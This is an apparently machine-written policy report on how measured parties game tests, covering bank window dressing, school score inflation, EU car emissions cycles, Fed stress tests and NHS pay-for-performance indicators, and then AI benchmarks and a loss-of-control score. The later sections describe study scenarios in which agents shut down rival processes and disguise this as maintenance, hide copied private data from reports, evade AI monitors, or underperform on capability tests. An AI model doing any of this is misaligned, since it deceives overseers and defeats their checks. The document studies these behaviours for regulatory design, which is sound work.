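A bank can lower an average of quarter-end values by shrinking temporarily four times a year, and European banks already cut repos by around 12.5% at the end of each quarter. With a daily average, a bank can report a 20% reduction only by being 20% smaller on average over the year, which is what the requirement is supposed to encourage.

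Some evidence suggests that averaging works. It comes from a different rule, the leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. European banks could calculate the ratio from quarter-end positions, while banks in some other jurisdictions had to use daily averages. One study that Naylor and colleagues cite found that European banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

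Averaging costs money, especially for smaller banks, and some assets are hard to value every day. The committee therefore considered softer rules for less important banks or for indicators that are hard to average. It warned that if some indicators had softer rules, banks could shift their window dressing to those indicators. It also planned a transitional year in which banks would report both year-end values and averages, so that supervisors could see how far the two differed before the series changed.

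The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018, and in 2019 it required more frequent figures for the leverage ratio, but the score went on using year-end values. In October 2026, the committee published its final amendments on window dressing, together with a consultation on the wider method (Basel Committee, 2026). The November list of important banks named the same 29 banks as a year earlier, though two changed buckets. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布，5家国有大行组别不变* (亓, 2026) reports that the complexity indicators, which include derivatives, had the most influence on changes in scores.

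With daily averages, the figures no longer depend on one shared date, but all 13 still come from the banks. Supervisors can accept this because both parties to a derivative or repo record it in their own books, so if a bank misreports its positions, another bank's accounts may contradict it. An AI developer's internal test log has no second copy unless the regulator requires one.

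## Regulators that hid or changed their tests

Banks in the Basel scheme always knew which day supervisors would measure them. Other authorities have hidden or changed their measures. American states write new school tests every year, the European Union replaced its laboratory test for cars, the US Federal Reserve kept its models of bank losses secret, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) retires indicators that it once paid doctors to meet. None of them drew indicators at random from a secret pool, so their records are only partial evidence on rotation. But they cover many years, and the people being tested had money or jobs at stake.

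### School tests with familiar questions

From 2002, American states had to test pupils in reading and maths every year, and schools with persistently low scores faced sanctions. States write new questions each year but use similar topics and formats, partly to keep results comparable, so teachers and publishers learn the pattern. One commercial guide to a Massachusetts maths exam advised pupils to memorise two sets of triangle sides, 3-4-5 and 5-12-13, because the exam used them often. A pupil who did so could find the missing side of many triangles without understanding Pythagoras' theorem.

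Score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in learning. Researchers usually look for it by comparing state results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of pupils. Teachers and schools face no consequences for the results, so the test can serve as an audit measure, like the unrewarded exam in the Kenyan prize trial.

State and national test results often differ. In Kentucky, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, enough to move an average pupil to the 77th percentile, but their national scores did not improve. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found in 2000 that gains on the Texas state test were several times as large as the state's gains on the national test. In New York, the share of eighth-graders whom the state rated proficient in maths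 rose from 54% in 2006 to 80% in 2009, while their national scores barely changed.

The tests cover somewhat different material, so a small difference in gains is weak evidence of score inflation. Pupils may also try less hard on the national test because nothing is at stake, but if they do so every year, their scores will be lower without the trend changing. Differences as large as Kentucky's are hard to explain without inflation.

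New York responded in 2010 by raising the score that counted as proficient. The share of pupils in grades three to eight who reached it in maths fell from 86% to 61% in one year, which made it look as if pupils had suddenly become worse at maths when they had not. The questions remained as predictable as before.

Replacing the test works better, though not for long. In the 1980s a large American school district switched to a different publisher's test, and third-graders' average maths score fell by about half a school year. Over the next four years the average climbed back to its old level. Researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when the district still used it. The pupils had become better at whichever test their teachers were preparing them for. In a district like this, only the first year's result after a switch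 is nearly unaffected by preparation, and it is also the hardest to compare with the previous year's.

### Audit questions inside the test

Separate audit tests are often unavailable, and differences in pupils' motivation can bias them. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) therefore proposes building the audit into the real test, and describes five designs for this. Some of the test's questions are audit questions, which examine the same skills as the ordinary ones but avoid the features that teachers have learned to expect. For example, if the ordinary questions always ask for the slope of a straight line on a graph, an audit question might describe the line in a table.

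Inflation shows up as an unusually large gap between scores on the ordinary questions and the audit questions. Suppose pupils without special preparation get 70% of the ordinary questions right and 64% of the audit questions, which are slightly harder. Pupils at a school that drills for the test get 85% and 67%. Their gap is 18 points instead of 6, so about 12 of their 15 extra points on the ordinary questions did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. This calculation depends on the gap among unprepared pupils, which is hard to measure once every school has prepared for years.

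*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes three pilot studies of the idea, each in a different grade, using maths tests in which earlier research had found inflation. The audit questions worked as expected in many comparisons, even though the studies were strongly biased against detecting inflation. That is encouraging, but the pilots did not test whether audit questions discourage inflation. States have not taken up the idea. The Nonpartisan Education Review, a critic of Koretz's work, quotes him as writing in 2020 that such redesigns "have not affected practice".

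Unlike rotation, this design lets an AI regulator replace only the audit questions and keep the ordinary ones, so their results stay comparable from year to year. Suppose the invented developer's agent once broke rules equally often in ordinary and audit scenarios. After the developer trains it on file handling, it breaks rules in 18 of 1,000 ordinary runs and 36 of 1,000 audit runs. If the two rates were still equal, chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 2% of the time.

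Audit scenarios can detect narrow training in this way, but they cannot detect an agent that recognises tests. Developers can also eventually learn to train for the audit scenarios.

### Cars that did well in the laboratory

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars and charges €95 per car for every gram per kilometre above the limit. A company that sells a million cars a year and exceeds its limit by 5 grams per kilometre pays €475 million. Until 2017 the official figures came from a laboratory test of about 20 minutes, in which every car followed the same 11-kilometre pattern of speeds. Carmakers could tune their cars to the pattern, test them without optional equipment, and declare a value up to 4% lower than the one they measured.

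The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that helped expose Volkswagen's cheating, has compared official figures with real fuel use for more than a decade. It estimated that real consumption exceeded the official figure by 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2016. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) gives the following average CO2 emissions for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars, in grams per kilometre. The road figures come from drivers who log their fuel use on a German website.

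| Measure | Built in 2009 | Built in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official value, old laboratory scale | 146 | 118 | −19.5% |
| Value on the road | 172 | 162 | −5.8% |

Official emissions fell by 28 grams, but emissions on the road fell by only 10 grams. The gap between the two doubled, from about 18% to 37%.

The EU phased in a longer and faster laboratory cycle from September 2017. The ICCT expected it to cut the gap between laboratory and road results roughly in half, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), but the group's Europe director, Peter Mock, warned that the new procedure also had loopholes. The ICCT converts between the cycles with an average factor of 1.21, so 118 grams on the old scale becomes about 143 on the new one. A road value of 162 is only about 13% above that. The new test thus reduced the gap by more than half without reducing carbon dioxide emissions. It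 gave buyers a more accurate official number, but emissions will fall only if the targets tighten and the test stays accurate.

The improvement has not lasted. Russel (2024), in *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim*, reports that the ICCT's estimate of the gap under the new cycle grew from 8% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022. The new cycle is as fixed and public as the old one, and carmakers have had time to learn it.

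### Converting the targets

A carmaker's target for 2020 used the old scale, so the EU had to convert the target before it could judge later cars on the new scale. From 2017 to 2020, carmakers ran the new test, and software estimated what each car would have scored on the old one. In about one case in ten, picked at random, the carmaker also had to run a physical test, which limited how far it could exploit the software.

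Then the EU gave each company a new target that kept its distance from the old one the same in proportion:

new target = new-cycle average in 2020 × (old target / old-cycle average in 2020)

Suppose a company averaged 98 grams on the old cycle in 2020, against a target of 95, and 119 on the new cycle. Its new target would be 119 × 95/98, or about 115. If it declared 124 grams on the new cycle instead of 119, the target would rise to about 120, and targets in later years would also be easier to meet. At a million cars a year, the extra 5 grams or so would save the company more than €450 million a year in charges.

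In 2018, EU officials found that carmakers were declaring new-cycle values about 4.5% above their own measurements on average, and 13% above in some cases. The EU then based the conversion on measured values. The high declarations may also explain part of the growth in the ICCT's gap. They made the official figures look closer to road use, and carmakers no longer had a reason to make them after 2020.

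A series break thus gives companies a new chance to game the measure, because results from the overlap years determine how strict the new scale will be. If an AI regulator replaced its test scenarios and converted each developer's old limit in the same way, a developer would get a looser limit if its agent did badly on the new scenarios during the overlap. To prevent this, the regulator would have to run those tests itself or select the runs from a set that the developer did not choose. An average conversion factor such as 1.21 also fits some cars much better than others, so it can favour one company over another even if nobody cheats.

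### Tests on the open road

The EU went further for air pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and made the test variable. Since 2017, new models have had to pass a 90- to 120-minute test drive on public roads while carrying a portable analyser. Traffic, weather and the exact route differ each time, so a carmaker cannot pass by tuning a car to one pattern of speeds.

In 2014, before this road test existed, the ICCT measured 15 modern diesels on the road and found that they emitted on average about seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. Later measurements of diesels built to pass the road test found far lower emissions. Carbon dioxide has no such road limit, and the gap between its laboratory and on-road emissions shrank when the laboratory test cycle changed, then grew again.

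This is the best evidence in these four records that unpredictable testing reduces gaming, but other differences could explain part of the result. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 brought large fines and much closer scrutiny of diesels in particular. Nitrogen oxides are also easier to cut, using equipment that already existed, whereas carbon dioxide falls only if the car burns less fuel. The road test was more varied but less precise than the laboratory test. Partly to allow for this uncertainty, the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

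### What the cars themselves record

The EU's newest source of evidence is a device that records a car's fuel use. According to the European Commission, cars registered since 2021 must carry one, and national authorities must also test cars already on the road to verify the official figures. Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* gives the first results from the devices, a gap between recorded and official fuel use of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels.

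These gaps are larger than the 14.1% that the ICCT found for 2022 in drivers' own logs. People who log every tank of fuel probably drive more carefully than average, so switching from their logs to the other source makes the gap look wider even if the cars haven't changed. Road figures can also rise for reasons other than gaming. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, found that the emissions of diesel cars in its fuel-card data had been rising since 2022, largely because the cars were getting heavier.

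ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2026) is the group's first analysis to use the on-board records, which cover about eight million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) adds that the group combined these records with consumption data from 300,000 cars in Germany. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, had the worst results, emitting about five times their official value on the road.

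Most of that gap comes from the assumed share of distance that drivers cover on the battery. If the engine emits 150 grams per kilometre and the formula assumes that drivers cover 80% of their distance on the battery, the official value is about 30 grams. If they actually cover 30%, the value should be 105. The EU corrected the assumption in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Mock considers even the 2025 correction insufficient.

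The ICCT has also proposed a general correction, described in newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024), that would adjust each carmaker's official emissions for what the on-board devices record. If the gap between a company's road and official emissions grew from 8% to 14%, for example, a simple version would multiply its official average by 1.14/1.08, which turns 100 grams into about 106. The company would gain nothing from doing better only in the laboratory, so carmakers could keep using the fixed laboratory cycle and the results would stay comparable.

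An AI regulator could adjust a developer's test results to reflect incidents in the same way, but this would be harder than it is with cars. Every car burns fuel on every trip, so its fuel use can be measured continuously. Covert rule-breaking by an AI agent is rarer, and the agent's own logs may not record it.

### Stress tests with secret models

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much the largest American banks would lose in an imagined severe recession. It publishes the scenario, including the paths of unemployment and house prices, and uses its own models to estimate losses from the scenario and each bank's detailed data. Since 2020 the result has determined part of the capital that a bank must hold. This part equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $1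 trillion of such assets, a tenth of a percentage point is $1 billion in capital.

For years the Fed described its stress-test models only in general terms, so that banks couldn't find and exploit the models' mistakes. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, half of type A and half of type B, and both types would lose 6% in a real recession. The model wrongly predicts 5% for A and 7% for B. The errors cancel, so the model predicts the correct total loss of $6 billion. If the bank knew the model, it could shift all its lending to type A and cut its predicted loss to $5 billion without becoming any safer. If every large bank did the same, they would all depend on the same type of loan, which would make the financial system more fragile.

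But banks can learn from results as well as from equations. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala found that projected losses for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated between the two years. Losses under the different 2014 scenarios were also highly correlated, so they recommended more varied scenarios. Some of this stability is legitimate, because a bank's business changes slowly, and a bank that can predict its result may not know which loans to sell to improve it. Still, changing the recession scenario each year does not make a test unpredictable if the same parts of the same banks always lose the most.

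Secrecy can deter gaming, but it can also discourage banks from making good investments. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams model a bank that can make a risky investment which may or may not be good for society. If the bank knows the regulator's model, it may choose harmful investments that pass the test. If it doesn't, it may avoid good investments for fear of failing. They show that when the regulator can choose how strict the pass mark is, secrecy is worse than disclosure if the regulator is uncertain enough about the bank.

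A regulator worried about loss of control might be glad if uncertainty about its tests made developers overcautious. A developer that does not know how the regulator will score long unsupervised jobs may postpone them. But it may also postpone a useful safety feature, such as a tool that lets its agent report another agent's mistakes, in case the test counts the reports as breaches.

### The Federal Reserve opens its models

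Banking groups also challenged the secrecy in court, suing the Fed in December 2024 to gain more say over the models and scenarios. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases individual capital requirements for large banks* (2025) reports that the Fed proposed in April 2025 to average each bank's results over two years. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on the models, changes to them, and a process for regular disclosure.

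The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will seek public comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Averaging begins in 2028, so that it covers only tests whose models the public could comment on, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

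Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. The average for 2027 and 2028 and the average for 2028 and 2029 both include 2028, so they differ by half the difference between 2029 and 2027. If results vary randomly around a steady level, the typical change from one year to the next is therefore half as large as it would be without averaging. Averaging also delays the effect of real changes, because when a bank takes on more risk, only half of the increase counts in the first year. Basel's planned averages catch temporary changes within a year, whereas the Fed's averages mainly smooth out differences between scenarios.

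The dissenting governor, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, wants the Fed to stop setting capital requirements with the test, which he considers increasingly hollow. He wants it to use stress tests flexibly instead, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. No capital requirement has yet come from a test under the new rules, so nobody can measure how much gaming the disclosure will cause.

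The final rules keep one defence that doesn't depend on secrecy. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that produces the larger loss will count, which works like judging by the worst score. A bank that protects itself against one kind of shock may be exposed to the other.

The Fed now asks for comment on its scenarios, so banks see them months early. It published its proposed scenarios for 2026 in October 2025 and announced in February that the final versions were substantially similar (Federal Reserve, 2026). The test started from the banks' balance sheets at the end of December, so banks had about two months to adjust to the recession in the proposed scenarios. To prevent this in later years, the Fed proposed moving the starting date back to 30 September, before the scenarios come out.

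The banks had little reason to adjust in 2026, because the Fed had frozen capital requirements until 2027. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the banks' total capital fell less than in any test since the 2020 reform. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) notes that the models were largely unchanged, so model changes cannot explain much of the smaller fall. But the scenarios change every year. For example, commercial property prices fell by 40% in the 2024 scenario and by 30% in the 2025 one. A smaller fall in capital may therefore mean sounder banks or a milder hypothetical recession. The Fed could separate the two effects by also testing the banks each year on one fixed scenario that does not affect their capital requirements.

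### Family doctors and retired indicators

In April 2004 the NHS began paying family doctors for meeting targets, such as controlling patients' blood pressure. The scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, started with more than 150 indicators and provided 20% to 25% of a practice's income, according to *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). Across 83 indicators, recorded care was typically 6.1 percentage points better after one year than earlier trends predicted, but only 0.7 points better after three years.

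Part of the gain came from gaming. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that the blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and at the target. The scheme also saturated, with more than three-quarters of practices in England earning over 90% of the available points in 2025–26, according to NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026).

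The NHS therefore retires indicators that have little left to reward, and spends the money on others. In April 2025 it retired 32 in England, 19 of which paid practices for keeping a list of patients with a particular disease, according to Primary Care IT's *Income Protected Indicators, Retired from 2025/26*. It also put more emphasis on preventing heart disease and strokes. Doctors know in advance which indicators count, so this is not rotation, but it shows what happens to work that stops counting, which matters for rotation too.

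An early study was reassuring. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) used the records of 644 practices to follow eight indicators that the NHS had retired in 2006 and 2011. Blood pressure checks stayed at 92% to 94%. The largest shortfall among the indicators retired in 2011 was 1.2 percentage points, for cholesterol checks in heart patients. The paper suggested that the NHS could keep most of the benefit of an old indicator while paying for a new one.

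Later studies found much sharper falls. In 2014 the NHS stopped paying for another group of indicators in England. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018) followed 12 of them in 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients, and recorded care fell for all 12 in the first year. Records of lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, and thyroid tests by 12.1. Six indicators that the NHS still paid for hardly changed. After three years, all 12 were still lower, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

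Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 but kept collecting some of the data, while England continued paying. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 indicators in the two countries. The table shows how far Scotland had fallen behind after three years, allowing for earlier trends.

| Indicator | How it enters the record | Difference, percentage points |
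|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Doctor ticks a box | −40.2 |
| Foot check for diabetics | Doctor ticks a box | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure under control, six indicators | Staff choose whether to enter it as a number that counts | −10.4 to −18.5 |
| Blood sugar under control, three indicators | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −2.1 to −5.0 |
| Flu vaccination, four indicators | Mostly medical records of treatment | −2.4 to −3.9, not statistically significant |
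| Blood-thinning drugs for heart disease | Prescribing system records it | −1.4, not statistically significant |

Indicators fell less where doctors had less freedom over the record, so much of the decline was probably in paperwork and not in care. The scheme also counted a missing reading as a failure, which magnified the effect for blood pressure. For example, a practice with 100 patients that measures 90 of them and finds 80 under control scores 80%. If it later records readings for only 75 and the same proportion of those are under control, its score drops to about 67%, even if nobody's blood pressure has changed.

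### Why the studies disagree

The stable results of 2014 and the steep falls that followed are compatible, because all eight indicators in the earlier study remained partly or indirectly rewarded. For example, a practice no longer earned money for measuring a diabetic's blood pressure, but it still earned money for controlling it, which required measuring it. Kontopantelis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The later studies mostly covered indicators whose rewards had fully ended, so they are better evidence of what happens when a measure is no longer rewarded. Ho and colleagues put the typical fall across 31 retired indicators at 10.7 points after one year and 12.8 after three.

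Those figures overstate the loss of care, for the reasons seen in the Scottish data. Morales and colleagues conclude that the effect on actual care was probably small but negative. Thyroid tests in England did fall, though, and laboratories record those automatically. Andrew Green of the doctors' union replied in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that some drops were to be expected because the scheme had paid for yearly tests that some patients did not need. An indicator can lead people to do too much of something, and a fall after the indicator is retired is then an improvement.

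Two smaller studies support the view that the payment itself made a difference. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* followed people with serious mental illness. Recording of their body mass index fell sharply when payment for it ended. The NHS later restored the payment, which let the researchers check that it was responsible, rather than some other change in those years. In Tower Hamlets in east London, 29 of 36 practices left the national scheme for a local one that rewarded broader care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found that performance on the national indicators fell only slightly, perhaps because those practices still had another reason to work on quality.

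An AI regulator that drops an indicator should therefore expect developers to neglect the work it measured, unless another indicator indirectly covers that work or the old one may return. A dropped indicator may return under random rotation, but not after an announced retirement. The regulator should also expect the recorded value to fall by more than the real quality of the work. If it stopped scoring developers on how often staff review an agent's logs, the number of signed review forms might drop by half while the number of actual reviews dropped by a tenth. The log system's automatic timestamps would be a better guide to the number of reviews than the forms.

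Most of the official data also ended when indicators were retired, because the NHS's central system stopped monitoring an indicator once it left the scheme. Kontopantelis and colleagues had to rebuild the figures from patients' records, and they dropped three indicators because the results were unreliable. But Scotland kept collecting data for three years after the payments stopped. Morales and colleagues recommend that others do the same, preferably with data that depend little on how doctors fill in the record.

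The overall score is also hard to follow over time. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2024-25* lists the changes since 2004, which took the maximum score from 1,050 points to 1,000, then 900, 559, 567 and 635. In 2019–20 alone, the NHS retired 28 indicators and introduced 19. NHS England warns that levels of achievement may not be directly comparable from year to year. A practice that earned 95% of its points in both 2010 and 2024 has met two largely different sets of targets. Statistical linking can't recover the trend unless the two sets have something in common.

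## AI indicators and benchmarks in use

AI developers and independent testers already publish scores on dozens of benchmarks, and outside groups score the companies themselves. Good scores attract customers and investors, so developers have a reason to game these measures even where no law penalises bad scores. A regulator could cheaply combine the measures into a portfolio, but it would first need to know how much they overlap.

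### How much the scores overlap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reviews work by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 in results from 591 models on twelve tests. Some correlations are much lower, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports one of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a set of hard knowledge questions.

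Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that one benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Benchmarks that cover only recent models may disagree more. A regulator mostly compares this year's models with one another, so the relevant correlation is probably below 0.73.

Overlap between benchmarks is reassuring for measuring general capability, but it is a problem for measuring safety if the safety scores also follow capability, which would then be a shared source of error. Ten indicators whose errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.73 would count as about 1.3 independent ones.

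Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score, which captured about 70% of the variation among 26 chat models, and compared it with various safety benchmarks. These included MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and Chatbot Arena, both of which researchers used to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score, and Chatbot Arena had 0.62. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted both almost equally well. A developer could therefore improve its alignment results by training a larger model, without any safety work. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety.

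For comparison, the paper gives a correlation of 0.82 between two American college admission tests in mathematics, and an average correlation of 0.68 among its capability benchmarks. This comparison makes the safety benchmarks look slightly worse than they are, because a combination of twelve benchmarks contains less noise than any single one, so most tests will correlate better with it. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, since one that gave random scores would also have a low correlation.

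Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in a larger follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and set aside eight that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. Benchmarks for knowledge and for reasoning ranked the models so similarly that they seemed to measure the same thing. But safety benchmarks on the same subject often disagreed. Many pairs of benchmarks on refusing harmful requests, on detecting unsafe content or on bias had correlations near zero or negative.

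Low correlations between benchmarks can mean that they are independent, as a portfolio needs, or that some of them measure the wrong thing. For example, a question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, might state that Maria and John often go to the gym together and ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report when they release a model, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

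Benchmarks that used an AI judge to grade free-form answers also produced similar rankings of models. Once Desai and colleagues accounted for this, sharing a subject did not predict any further similarity. A regulator that chose five safety topics but scored them all with AI judges might therefore have far fewer than five independent indicators. Rausand advises engineers to look for shared components of this kind.

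Desai and colleagues found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which count how often a model turns down harmless ones. Using both tests makes the refusal score harder to game, because a developer that made its model refuse almost everything would get a bad over-refusal score. The study used only benchmarks with single questions and answers, so its results do not show whether tests of agents on long jobs overlap in the same way.

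### A score for loss of control

Most safety benchmarks cover one kind of behaviour. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined measures of many kinds of behaviour into a single number. They borrowed from criminology the idea that harmful acts happen when motive, ability and weak control come together. They used 29 tasks to measure 13 aspects of a model's behaviour, and grouped the aspects into three factors. They scored each aspect from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk.

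| Factor | Aspects | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, flattery | Choose between an AI and an equally competent person |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear hazards | Fix real faults in software projects |
| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Explain a suspicious deletion to an AI monitor |

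Each factor is the average of its aspects, and the overall score is

motive × capability × evasion

Huang and colleagues multiply the factors because they think loss of control requires all three. A model with bad aims and the ability to pursue them is still controllable if monitors catch it. The models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Unlike the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels, the score gives each model a number before any incident happens.

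The team built 400 simulated cases, 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios, to test whether the score predicts failures. In one scenario, an agent that is short of memory on a shared computer can shut down a rival agent's program and describe this as routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful action and an AI monitor missed it.

Across 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate. Across all pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, and within the four groups of scenarios it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. A straight-line prediction from the score would explain about 70% of the variation between models and about a third of the variation between pairs. The score was therefore better for comparing the overall risk of models than for predicting where a particular model would fail.

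With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95, by a standard approximation. Five of the 13 are from Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not fully independent tests of the score.

The larger weakness is that the scenarios are built from the same aspects as the score. Each scenario combines one aspect from each factor, and the team compared it with a score based on only those three aspects. In one example, an agent collecting web data finds a link to private records, copies them out of curiosity and leaves this out of its report. If models that score high on the curiosity tasks also fail here, the tasks probably measure what Huang and colleagues intended. But this does not show that the 13 aspects are the ones that would matter in a real loss of control. A danger that the team left out would be missing from both the score and the scenarios, so the two could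 still correlate strongly.

Some scenarios also push the model towards failure. In one, the agent's instructions tell it to save a copy of attack software in a hidden folder before deleting the original, so a failure partly reflects the agent following bad instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was both the monitor and the evaluator that later decided whether the harmful action had happened. The evaluator could inspect the agent's full log, but if GPT-4.1 missed an action in both roles, the case counted as safe. The failure rates may therefore omit the best-hidden misbehaviour.

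So far nobody has had a reason to game the score. Suppose the invented developer's agent scores 0.2 on curiosity, 0.4 on self-preservation, 0.4 on power-seeking, 0.5 on favouring AI and 0.5 on flattery. These average to a motive factor of 0.40, and multiplying that by 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion gives an overall score of 0.12. The developer could train the agent to pick the human when a question offers a choice between a person and an equally competent AI. If this cut the score for favouring AI to 0.1, the motive factor would fall to 0.32 and the overall score to 0.096. The reported risk would be a fifth lower, although the agent would be just as inclined to protect itself from shutdown. The developer could also lower the overall score by testing the agent's hacking skills half-heartedly, which would reduce its capability score.

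The team showed that working on the measured aspects can reduce failures. When they trained one Qwen model on the motives where it scored worst, its failure rate in the scenarios fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which forms of evasion the model was best at reduced the rate to 30% without any training, and doing both reduced it to 22%. But the team wanted fewer failures and kept its training material separate from the 400 cases. A developer that wanted only a lower score would train on the tasks used to calculate it. A regulator could check for this by rerunning the scenarios as an audit measure. If the score halved while failures fell by only a tenth, most of the improvement in the score would come from gaming.

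Huang and colleagues expect to replace tasks as AI changes but keep the three factors and the formula. This would keep the score relevant, but scores of 0.12 from different sets of tasks would not mean the same thing.

### New questions and hidden questions

Benchmarks quickly become less useful. *One Capability or Many?* cites a 2026 analysis that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be saturated. A high score may reflect real progress or memorised answers, and one way to find out is to test models on new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems, and some models scored almost 10 percentage points lower on the new ones. Haimes and colleagues did the same for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found gaps that sometimes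 exceeded 10 points.

Gaps of this size are large enough to change how developers rank. The loss-of-control score is vulnerable to the same problem, because many of its tasks use or adapt public questions. Memorising the answers to a hacking quiz would make a model look more dangerous, while practising the questions about power-seeking would make it look safer.

Some benchmark owners therefore keep changing the questions. LiveBench regularly adds new ones based on recent competitions, research papers and news, and ARC Prize has released new versions of its ARC-AGI reasoning tests. A lower score on a new version is only weak evidence that models had memorised answers to the old one, because the new tasks may be harder or of a different kind. The results of Zhang and Haimes are easier to interpret because their new questions imitated the old ones.

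Other owners hide the questions. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST does this in its test of face-recognition systems. NIST keeps the test images secret, often even after the evaluation is over. It tests every company's system on the same data in the same environment, then publishes detailed results. An AI regulator that wanted this protection would probably have to run the developer's model on computers the developer could not monitor.

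### Gaming a test that changes every day

Chatbot Arena should be hard to prepare for, because its users keep supplying new questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of its comparisons, covering 243 models, and found several ways companies could still gain an advantage. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but most of the paper's findings rest on counts and experiments that others could repeat.

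Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best, as Meta reportedly did with LLaMA-4. To measure how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was due to chance, but a company that published only the better copy would have ranked above those four models. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

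Private versions also brought in more of the test questions. The team received 5.9% of the questions with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Old questions are useful because people ask some of them again. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, and 9% were repeated in the same or nearly the same form.

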